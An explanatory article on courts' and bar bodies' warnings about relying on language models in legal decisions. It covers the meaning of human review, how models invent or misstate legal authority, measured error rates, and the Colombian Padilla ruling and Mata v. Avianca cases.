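# Warnings against relying on language models in legal decisions, and the requirement of human review

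## Language models, legal decisions and what human review means

Since 2023, courts, bar associations and governments have warned lawyers and judges about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The warnings differ in tone and legal force. Under most of them, a lawyer or judge may use a model for help, but a named person must check its output and is responsible for the result.

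In October 2026, the judges of England and Wales accepted AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Judges must have "reviewed, verified and approved" anything an AI produced before they use it, and they remain answerable for it, according to the passage quoted in Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Lawyers already had a matching duty. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that anyone who researches the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them professionally. The court compared this to relying on a trainee's work, where the lawyer who uses the work is responsible for any mistakes the trainee made.

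Human review here means that a responsible person examines a model's output and can reject it before it has legal effect. The laborious part is verification, which means comparing each citation, quotation and fact with its original source. Much of the trouble since 2023 has come from people who approved documents without verifying them.

### What a language model does, and what a legal database does

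A language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes sentences and pages by repeating this prediction. A chatbot is a program that lets a user converse with such a model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns English judges that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases". They produce the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer.

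A legal database stores judgments by reference, so a search for a reference retrieves either the judgment or nothing. A chatbot generates its answer, which can look like a report of a real case even if the case does not exist. This is how fabricated authority, meaning a case, quotation or statute that a model made up, ends up in court papers. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and some legal products connect a model to a publisher's collection of cases. The user then has a source to open, but the model still generates the description of it.

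Verification therefore means checking a chatbot's output against other sources. The High Court listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. According to the judiciary's guidance, AI tools can help a judge find material that the judge would recognise as correct but does not have to hand, and are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify.

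Language models also differ from the statistical risk scores, such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, that American courts use in bail and sentencing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains that most of these scores apply classical statistics to a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, to predict whether a person will reoffend or miss a court date. The scores contain no legal arguments or case citations. The judge still makes the decision, and the evidence so far shows that the scores have at most modest effects on it.

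### The steps of a legal decision

To decide a case, a judge works out what happened, finds the relevant law and applies it to the facts. Where the law leaves a choice, such as how long to give a debtor to pay, the judge exercises discretion. The judge then gives reasons, so that the losing side knows why it lost and an appeal court can examine the reasoning.

Written judgments in common-law countries such as England and the United States roughly follow the order given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling on that question and the result. According to the same entry, most cases involve no dispute about the law. They depend on who did what, when and to whom. This matters for human review because checking citations guards only against errors in finding the law. A model's summary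 of a witness statement can be badly wrong even if every citation in the document is correct.

The English position statement follows these steps fairly closely. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement bars AI from determining outcomes and from displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. That list does not include legal research, which is where the invented cases came from. The judiciary's 2025 guidance names legal research among the tasks for which it does not recommend AI, but this is much weaker than a prohibition.

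An invented case is especially damaging in a common-law system, where earlier decisions partly make up the law. In some other legal systems, an earlier decision is at most good evidence of what the law is, and a court must justify its own decision by legislation or other legal materials. In a common-law system, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling even if it thinks the ruling was wrong, unless it can "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower rule. Some courts can also overrule earlier decisions, within limits. A judge who accepts a fabricated case therefore accepts a rule that no court ever made, and if that judge sits in a higher court, the courts below may have to apply it.

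A subtler problem is that a model can cite a real case for a rule the case does not support. This is misrepresented authority, and a reviewer who confirms only that the case exists will miss it. The binding part of a judgment, or *ratio*, seldom appears in a single sentence, so readers have to work it out from the whole text. In the encyclopedia's example, a court held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a person who fell ill after drinking from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, although the two had no contract. The rule could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

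### Three arrangements under one name

People who promise a "human in the loop" can mean different things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual scheme: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For a single court case, it is more useful to ask whether the judge or the model produces the first assessment. A judge may decide the case and only *consult* the model, the model may write the decision and a judge *approve the draft*, or the system may decide by itself, with a judge available to hear an *appeal*.

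In a hypothetical small claim, a decorator seeks £2,400 from a homeowner for painting a house. The homeowner refuses to pay because the paint in the hall peeled within a month. The file contains a quotation, the invoice, forty text messages and six photographs. In one message, the decorator admits skipping the primer.

Under consultation, the judge reads the file and hears both sides. She has the model put the text messages in date order and asks it to remind her of the rule on reducing the price for poor work. She looks the rule up in the statute, finds that the hall was badly done, takes off £400 and gives judgment for £2,000. If the model had misstated the rule, she would have had the statute and her own understanding of the case to check it against.

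With draft approval, the model first writes a complete judgment, which awards the full £2,400 and explains that the homeowner has not proved any defect. The draft leaves out the message about the primer, and the judge will discover the omission only if she reads the messages herself. The judiciary's guidance requires her to do so, because judges "must always read the underlying documents". But that reading takes up a good part of the time the draft was supposed to save.

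Some private arbitrators already review awards drafted by AI. The American Arbitration Association, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, describes a service for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. The parties first confirm that the system has summarised their submissions correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A trained human arbitrator must catch any errors in the draft, revise it where necessary and issue the award. The association reports that early testing cut the time by 20 to 25 percent and the cost by 35 percent or more. Asking the parties to check the summaries is a good idea, since they know the facts and have a strong incentive to point out mistakes. But they never see the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the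 arbitrator changed.

In the appeal arrangement, the system orders the homeowner to pay £2,400 the same afternoon, without a judge looking at the case. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and so head of civil justice in England and Wales, has proposed something like this for personal injury claims. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), he suggested that claimants might prefer an AI to set their damages at once rather than wait two years for a similar answer from a judge, especially if they could still appeal to a human. But the right to appeal protects the homeowner only if he uses it. He has to notice that the decision did not take the message about the primer into account, know that he can appeal, and think £400 is worth the effort. A fresh hearing would then give him a human decision, though a later one, while an appeal limited to mistakes in the system's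 reasons would give him much less.

The three arrangements differ most clearly when the human does nothing. Under consultation, no decision is made, and under draft approval, the draft remains a draft. Under the appeal arrangement, the order stands and the decorator can enforce it. If human review means a chance to reject the output before it has legal effect, an appeal counts only if the order stays on hold until the time for appealing has passed.

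Legal Futures' *Vos* reports a lecture in which Vos called the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions "hard to draw". Vos predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 machine-made decisions would end up approving them under pressure of time and money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises the same concern more generally, warning that approval of each decision, the strongest and slowest kind of control, decays into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, adds to the pressure to approve.

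Consultation can also drift toward draft approval. Marc Clément, a presiding judge at the administrative tribunal in Lyon, has pointed out that European and French rules against automated decisions are easy to get around, according to a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024). The machine does the calculation and "advises" an official, who then formally decides. Similarly, without any change in the rules, a judge who asks the model who should win before opening the file has moved most of the way from consulting it to approving its draft.

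### How binding a warning is

The documents containing these warnings also differ greatly in legal force. Guidance is the weakest, since it is only advice. This category includes the English judiciary's AI guidance and its position statement, which the judges who issued them can revise without asking Parliament. Guidance can still point to a binding duty. In *Ayinde*, the High Court quoted warnings from several professional bodies, then turned to the codes of conduct, which forbid lawyers to mislead the court. A lawyer who breaks those rules risks a costs order or a referral to the regulator and, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

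The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes, and one of its committees issues professional ethics opinions on what the rules mean. These opinions are "not binding on any court or disciplinary authority", according to Rutgers Law School's *Legal Ethics Research Guide*, but lawyers consider them highly persuasive. A lawyer who ignores one risks discipline if the local disciplinary body reads the rule the same way.

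A court order binds the people to whom the judge addresses it, while a practice direction sets procedure for a whole class of cases. In England the Lord or Lady Chief Justice, or a judge whom the Chief Justice nominates, makes practice directions under statutory powers and with the Lord Chancellor's agreement. ICLR's *Practice direction* quotes a Court of Appeal ruling that a practice direction has "no legislative force" and carries no authority where it is wrong in law. But an individual judge may not ignore or rewrite one, as the court held in the planning case that Estates Gazette's *Bovale Ltd v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* summarises. A practice direction on AI would therefore constrain lawyers and judges in a way that guidance cannot. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Directions* records that the Chief Justice nominated the Master of the Rolls to make them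 for the civil courts. Sir Colin Birss, who issued the position statement of October 2026 as lead judge for AI, was due to become Master of the Rolls a month later.

*AI in Arbitration* (Vos, 2026) argues that the right to a human judicial decision is so deeply entrenched in Britain's constitutional settlement that removing it would take legislation. Vos also doubts that an AI could be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though others disagree. In arbitration the parties choose their own procedure, and Vos sees little to stop two companies from agreeing to let a machine settle their dispute. The decorator and the homeowner are in a county court and have made no such agreement. On Vos's view, letting a machine decide their case would take an Act of Parliament, not just a change to the judges' own guidance.

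## Why language models invent law, and how often

A language model produces false citations by the same process as true ones, so the false ones look just as convincing. A lawyer cannot identify them by reading the brief, however carefully.

### How a model writes a citation

American case citations follow a fixed pattern. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give this example: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The numbers direct a reader to volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, where the case should start on page 348 and the relevant passage should be on pages 352 and 353. The brackets give the court, which is the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, and the year. The reference is real, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

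A model could produce such a citation in a few steps. Suppose it has just generated a sentence about what a grand jury may demand. In legal writing, such a sentence usually ends with a citation, so a case name is likely to come next. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" is a good candidate because many cases have that title. The model then generates a volume number, "F.2d" and a page number, each a likely continuation of the text so far, without checking what is in volume 995.

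The method works well for a famous case because the training text repeats its name and numbers together many times. For an obscure case, the most likely number may just be a typical one. The results in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. Models made fewer errors about the Supreme Court than about the trial courts, and for most models, errors about Supreme Court cases dropped sharply for the most prominent tenth of cases. When asked who wrote an opinion, Meta's Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a celebrated early justice, far too often.

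The model could in principle answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, as summarised in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), explain that it often guesses instead because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

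Demir also tested the habit with a quiz built from American court opinions. The model sees a passage that cites a case and must choose which of several one-line rulings the passage attributes to that case. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions, and in 1,670 of them replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from another case. Six text-generating models picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions, even though none was right. Most were inexpensive models run with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better.

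Asking a chatbot whether a case it cited is real doesn't help much either, at least if the chatbot can't search. The four models that Dahl and colleagues tested tended to say that any case was real, and all four were more confident than their accuracy justified.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

The obvious remedy is to let the program look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system can find the case record and copy the year instead of producing a plausible one.

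This helps a great deal when the model receives the right documents. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 invented nothing when its prompt contained all the relevant sources. In ordinary research, however, a person or a program has to find those sources first, and legal searches go wrong in ways that searches for simple facts do not. A search engine looks for similar text, but a judgment's authority depends on which court gave it, when, and how later courts treated it. Two passages can have nearly identical wording when only one is still law.

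Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names matched, and attributed it to Wilgarten, although a different judge had written it. In another test, they asked the tool to explain the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept.

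A model can retrieve the right document and still misread it. A rival tool on Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters, reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited was describing what the game's owner, the defendant, had announced. Judgments contain many passages that can be misread this way, because a judge normally sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's bad answers, so better search alone would not have fixed most of them. At Lexis, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%.

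### Five kinds of error, and how to catch them

The simplest error is the invented case. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", an example Liu and colleagues took from real court filings. No such case exists, so a database lookup finds nothing. In a variant of this error, a real reference is given a false name, as in the grand jury citation above. A lookup can reveal this too, if the person checking compares the names rather than stopping once a case opens.

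That check misses an invented quotation from a genuine case. In a Colorado lawsuit against a video game company, the plaintiff attributed a sentence on the power of courts "to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the decision does not contain that sentence. Finding such an error requires the full text of the judgment, which a computer can search for the quoted words without understanding the case.

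Misrepresented authority is harder to detect. Westlaw's tool gave Magesh and colleagues an answer that misstated the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. According to the answer, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. The case is real and its name and subject are correct, so only someone who reads the decision will notice the error. Courts often see this kind of error. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in one public tracker involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

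Language models may also cite law that a court has overruled or a legislature has amended. American lawyers check for overruled cases with a citator, a service that marks each case according to how later courts treated it. But a citator can miss the error when a model cites one case and takes its rule from another. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion, it applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that merely described *Casey*, and the citator marked that case favourably.

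A model can also err by applying the current version of a statute when the court must apply an older one. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai woman who died with no spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed her old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute did not include siblings. Parliament added them in 2015. A model that used today's text cited the correct section but got the case wrong. About half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed. Catching such errors requires a database that keeps dated versions of statutes and a reader who knows which date matters.

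The last kind is law from the wrong country. Suppose an English homeowner asks a chatbot how long a decorator has to sue on a written contract. The limit in England is six years, but the chatbot might say four and cite California's Code of Civil Procedure, which does set a four-year limit there. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) calls this jurisdictional confusion. Checking that the cited section exists and is in force would not catch the error. A lawyer would notice the word "California" at once, but a homeowner may not, and neither would have that clue if the chatbot gave the rule without a citation.

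An existence check can catch invented cases and a text search can catch invented quotations, but the other three need a person who reads the source and knows what law applies. An existence check can also wrongly flag real citations. Ovcharov checked the citations in 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of the same database, built about ten weeks apart. The share that appeared fabricated was 15% to 21% with the smaller version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the larger one. All 54 distinct citations flagged using the smaller version turned out to be real. A missing result in a free database is therefore a reason to look elsewhere, but only weak evidence that the citation is invented.

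Legal databases can also include invented cases. In June 2023 a New York judge attached an invented case to an opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the case's text and added links to the fake citations in it. They removed it within days, and now put warnings on opinions that discuss invented authority.

Another model can do some of the checking, but it misses errors and raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave several models search tools and excerpts from legal briefs, most of them real briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to catch, partly because the official page numbers of many cases are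 available only in paid databases.

### The first measurements, in 2024

Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and wrote fourteen kinds of question about them, from whether the case existed to what it decided. They put more than 800,000 queries to four models, none of which could look anything up. They checked the answers against a key where they had one. For harder questions, such as a case's central holding, they asked twice and counted contradictions, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. That method misses any error the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

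On the questions with an answer key, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. Asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, the models did about as well as random guessing. These high error rates are not rates of fabricated citation. Naming the wrong judge counted as an error, and the random sample of federal cases included thousands that no lawyer would normally cite.

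LexisNexis was meanwhile advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, largely the same team of researchers, then tested the commercial tools. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

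The advertisement was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents, but a lawyer who relies on a citation needs the document to support the point. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, including many about recent changes in the law and disagreements between courts, so 17% to 33% is probably higher than the rate on routine queries. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, and Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

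### Error rates in 2026

Since then, the best models have almost stopped inventing statutes. The improvement for case law is large but less steady, and errors about what a source says remain common.

The clearest evidence on case law comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted only invented cases and mismatched names as errors. The error rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Each version was the default free model of its time, the one a self-represented litigant would most likely have used. Part of the rise may be because GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, while its successors cite more cases per document and more obscure ones.

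For statutes, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models in the autumn of 2026 on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.2%. The worst open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) invented 53% of the sections it cited. How often AI invents law therefore depends heavily on the model, and a judge who reads a brief usually can't tell which one the author used.

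The same models may be less reliable on cases than on statutes. A statute book is a finite, numbered list, while there are millions of judgments with similar names. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got 67% of their references to precedents wrong, but only 15% of their references to legislation. Reliability also varies by jurisdiction. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) found that three freely available models answered almost perfectly about articles of the European Union's data protection law, in both English and Arabic, but gave false citations most of the time for Saudi Arabia's equivalent. The models stated 91% of the false citations with high confidence.

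*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a law that does not exist, but 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. A test that counted only invented laws would therefore have missed most of the errors. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right, so a reviewer would still have to catch about one error in every ten citations.

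Full research tasks are harder still. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, released between February and June 2026, on 413 questions written by practising American lawyers. The models could search the web and a database of cases. An answer passed only if it met all the lawyers' criteria, nine on average, and every source checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. Only 42.9% of its answers passed, but it earned 85% of the available marks, so most of its failures were good answers with something missing. Without the search tools, its pass rate was 8.7%. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. A reviewer who checked only the legal reasoning would have passed those answers. Stronger models have been released since June.

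These studies count different things, so no single figure can be compared with the 17% to 33% from 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It examined eight systems that combine retrieval with somewhat older models. The best, built on GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers about European data protection law and 8% of its answers about a national civil code. The worst did so in nearly half.

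### Why a small error rate still matters

A legal brief can contain dozens of citations. If a brief has 30 and each has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are real is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. About 26% of such briefs would contain at least one invented citation. In general, for an error rate *p* and *n* citations, the chance of at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

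| Chance that a citation is invented | Chance of at least one in a 30-citation brief |
|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's rate in the test by Liu and colleagues) | 87% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If 0.1% of citations are invented, the risk looks acceptable for one lawyer, but a court that receives a thousand such briefs can expect about 30 with an invented case. The risk grows with the length of the brief, and at the same rate a brief with 60 citations has a nearly 6% chance of including at least one invented case.

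The calculation assumes that citation errors are independent, which is surely wrong. If the model's training data included little about a field, all its citations in that field are at risk. An invented case also becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it may generate more invented cases in support of the first. Errors therefore cluster, and fewer briefs contain them than the calculation suggests, though the affected briefs contain several.

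The figures from Das and colleagues show this bunching for claims rather than citations. In one of their weaker systems, answers on the civil code contained about six claims, and about 18% of the claims in an average answer were unsupported or false. Of these answers, 46% had at least one such claim, and more than half of those had two or more. If the errors had been independent, roughly 60% to 70% of the answers would have had at least one. A lawyer who finds one invented case in a draft should expect to find others.

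## The two cases of 2023 that prompted the warnings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following March, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had quoted it in a judgment, and a New York lawyer had used it to research a court filing. The judge announced publicly that he had used it, while the lawyer's use came to light because his opponents could not find the cases he cited.

### Four questions in a Cartagena judgment

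The Colombian case concerned a young boy with autism who needed regular therapy. His mother, whom the published ruling calls Blanca to protect the family, was single and lived in extreme poverty. She asked their health insurer to waive its fees and pay for transport to the therapy. By her account, the insurer asked for documents but never processed the waiver, and did not reply about transport. Blanca then brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for asking a judge to protect fundamental rights. The insurer responded that autism is not strictly a mental disability, so the exemption she relied on did not cover her son. She won in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

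Judge Juan Manuel Padilla rejected the appeal in a seven-page judgment dated 30 January 2023. It came out the next day, so some accounts date it to the 31st. Padilla cited the relevant articles of the constitution and a similar earlier case, and found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's treatment. He then said he would use AI to extend the arguments for his decision, and copied in four questions to ChatGPT with its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reproduced the full exchange in its ruling *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024).

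Padilla first asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees. ChatGPT answered yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. He asked whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, and ChatGPT said they probably would if the fees were harming the child's right to health, though every case is different. When he asked whether the fees were a barrier to care, it said they could be. Finally, he asked whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. ChatGPT said the Court had, but named no cases.

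Law 1753 is a real statute, but it enacted a national development plan and has little to do with therapy fees. When the Constitutional Court later examined the exemption, it relied on laws from 2011 and 2013 and a decree from 2022. ChatGPT had given the right answer but cited the wrong law for it, an error that checking that the law exists would not catch. Padilla's legal basis for consulting a chatbot was also weak. He cited a 2022 law on information technology in the courts, which deals with matters such as virtual hearings and electronic documents and does not mention AI.

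### Padilla's defence and Gutiérrez's objections

Padilla wrote in the judgment that he wanted to spend less time drafting, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he would use ChatGPT's text only after corroborating it. He defended the practice on Colombian radio that week. According to Courthouse News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling*, he argued that ChatGPT did work a secretary used to do, that it could speed up the justice system, and that judges who question it "do not stop being judges, thinking beings". He expected many colleagues to do the same.

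Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at Rosario University who works on AI regulation, was among the first to object. In Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), he argued that Padilla had treated the chatbot as an oracle. Its answers filled two of the judgment's seven pages and addressed the main legal questions in the case. Padilla had promised to corroborate them, but Gutiérrez found no sign in the text that anyone had. He put the same questions to ChatGPT and got somewhat different answers. When he asked it for Constitutional Court cases that supported its answers, it invented the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that did not exist.

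Gutiérrez also doubted that the method would save time, because a judge who checks everything properly loses most of the time the chatbot saved. That objection is serious for a long judgment full of citations. In this case, though, ChatGPT had named one statute, and Padilla or a clerk could have looked it up in a few minutes, so leaving the wrong law in the judgment is harder to excuse.

Padilla's comparison with a secretary has a similar weakness, because a secretary who brings a judge a statute can explain where it came from and why it applies. In another radio remark that Gutiérrez quotes, Padilla said ChatGPT helps judges to "choose the best of these texts from the Internet". A judge who believes that the program selects existing texts has little reason to suspect that it might invent one.

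Ten days after Padilla's judgment, María Victoria Quiñones, a magistrate on an administrative tribunal elsewhere in Colombia, quoted ChatGPT in an order about a hearing in the metaverse, a shared virtual space. She had asked it what an avatar is and how to verify participants' identities. The questions were technical, but Gutiérrez pointed out that a fair hearing depends on knowing who is taking part.

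### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Constitutional Court chooses which tutela judgments to review. In April 2023 it declined to review Padilla's, but it later agreed to after two of its judges and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. It heard testimony from Padilla and gathered opinions from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI, among others.

The Corte Constitucional also ran a small experiment in March 2024. Three members of staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5, the version he had used, from separate devices and accounts. One used his exact words. The others introduced themselves first, one as a Colombian labour judge and one as a law student. None of them got the plain "yes" that Padilla had received on the fees. His exact question produced a general answer that the rules vary from country to country. ChatGPT told the "labour judge" that an exemption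 might depend on the type of disability and the family's finances, and cited a different law as authority. The court concluded that the answers change over time and with the context the user supplies, so a judge has to check them against other sources.

The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. Its answer was no, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool knows its own limits. The answer is weak evidence of that, since the model produced it in the same way as all its other answers.

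The Court gave its ruling, T-323, on 2 August 2024. The main question was whether Padilla or ChatGPT had decided the case, because the constitutional right to due process includes a decision by a competent human judge who gives real reasons. The Court held that Padilla had decided it, since he had identified the law, applied it to the facts and reached his conclusion before he consulted ChatGPT. His judgment was therefore valid, but the Court called his use of ChatGPT improper because it fell short on transparency and responsibility. He had met the standard for privacy, since he typed in no personal details about the boy or the parties.

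The evidence for this order of events was Padilla's testimony and the layout of his judgment, in which the AI text comes last. The layout proves little, as a judge can write the sections in any order. But his account is plausible, because the lower court had already reached the same result and he cited a closely similar precedent that supported it.

The decision would be harder to defend if Padilla had consulted ChatGPT first and based his reasons on the answers. The Court warned that a judgment violates due process and is invalid if its reasoning rests on false material from an AI. It also said that a backlog of cases does not excuse putting unchecked AI text into judgments, though it acknowledged that checking the text could leave courts with more work than before.

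### The criteria for judges, and the guidelines

Ruling T-323 lists twelve principles for judges and court staff. The English version in CMS's *The Constitutional Court of Colombia pronounces on the use of generative artificial* (2024) includes transparency, "seriousness and verification", human control and "non-substitution of human rationality". Under that last principle, a judge may use a model for help but may not delegate the decision to it. The Court was especially firm that only a human judge may weigh evidence.

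The Court allowed judges to ask general-purpose chatbots for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult on the health rights of autistic children, but not how to resolve a case. Judges must treat even the permitted answers as risky. By that standard, Padilla should not have asked whether judges should grant such tutelas, even though he had already made up his mind when he asked.

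Transparency also requires more than Padilla provided. The Corte Constitucional expects judges to tell the parties that they used AI, explain how the tool works and what its limits are, show what part its output plays in the decision, and justify using it at all. They should also say how they learned to use it, for example through training. Responsibility means checking that the information is real and fits the case. Meeting all these requirements may well take a judge longer than looking up the statute.

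The Court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the judiciary, to publish guidelines within four months of receiving the ruling. In a statement on 13 August 2024, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) promised to comply and suggested that AI could help with administration, document management, and correcting and summarising texts. The council sent the ruling to all judicial staff with a plain-language explanation in September, and adopted the guidelines in December.

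The review gave Blanca more than either earlier judgment had. The Court found that the insurer had granted the exemption but had not told the clinics, which sometimes still tried to charge her. It also found that the lower courts had been too narrow in ordering transport only for a particular set of therapy sessions, and it extended the transport to the boy's other medical appointments. All four of Padilla's questions to ChatGPT had been about fees, so even perfect answers would not have revealed that his order covered too little transport.

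### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata filed this lawsuit in February 2022, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss it as too late. His lawyers needed to show that something had paused the two-year period, and they argued that the airline's bankruptcy had done so.

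Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in New York's state courts. This case had moved to a federal court where he was not admitted, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) explains that their firm subscribed to a legal database with limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

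Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Convention, rather than asking whether it does. ChatGPT made the argument without citing any cases, so he asked for case law in support, then for specific rulings, then for "more cases". In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions. He used the firm's database to confirm two of the cases ChatGPT gave him, but did no other successful research.

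LoDuca filed the document on 1 March 2023 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked it for style and large grammatical errors but had not read any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions, and neither lawyer withdrew the filing.

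Judge P. Kevin Castel then searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation when Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April, LoDuca filed the excerpts Schwartz had collected, without mentioning ChatGPT. They covered all the decisions but one, which LoDuca said he could not locate.

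A careful reader would have been suspicious of the excerpts. In the most important one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the plaintiff is at first a widow suing over her husband's death, then a man who missed a flight because of overbooking. The text cites other cases that do not exist and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the invented decisions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

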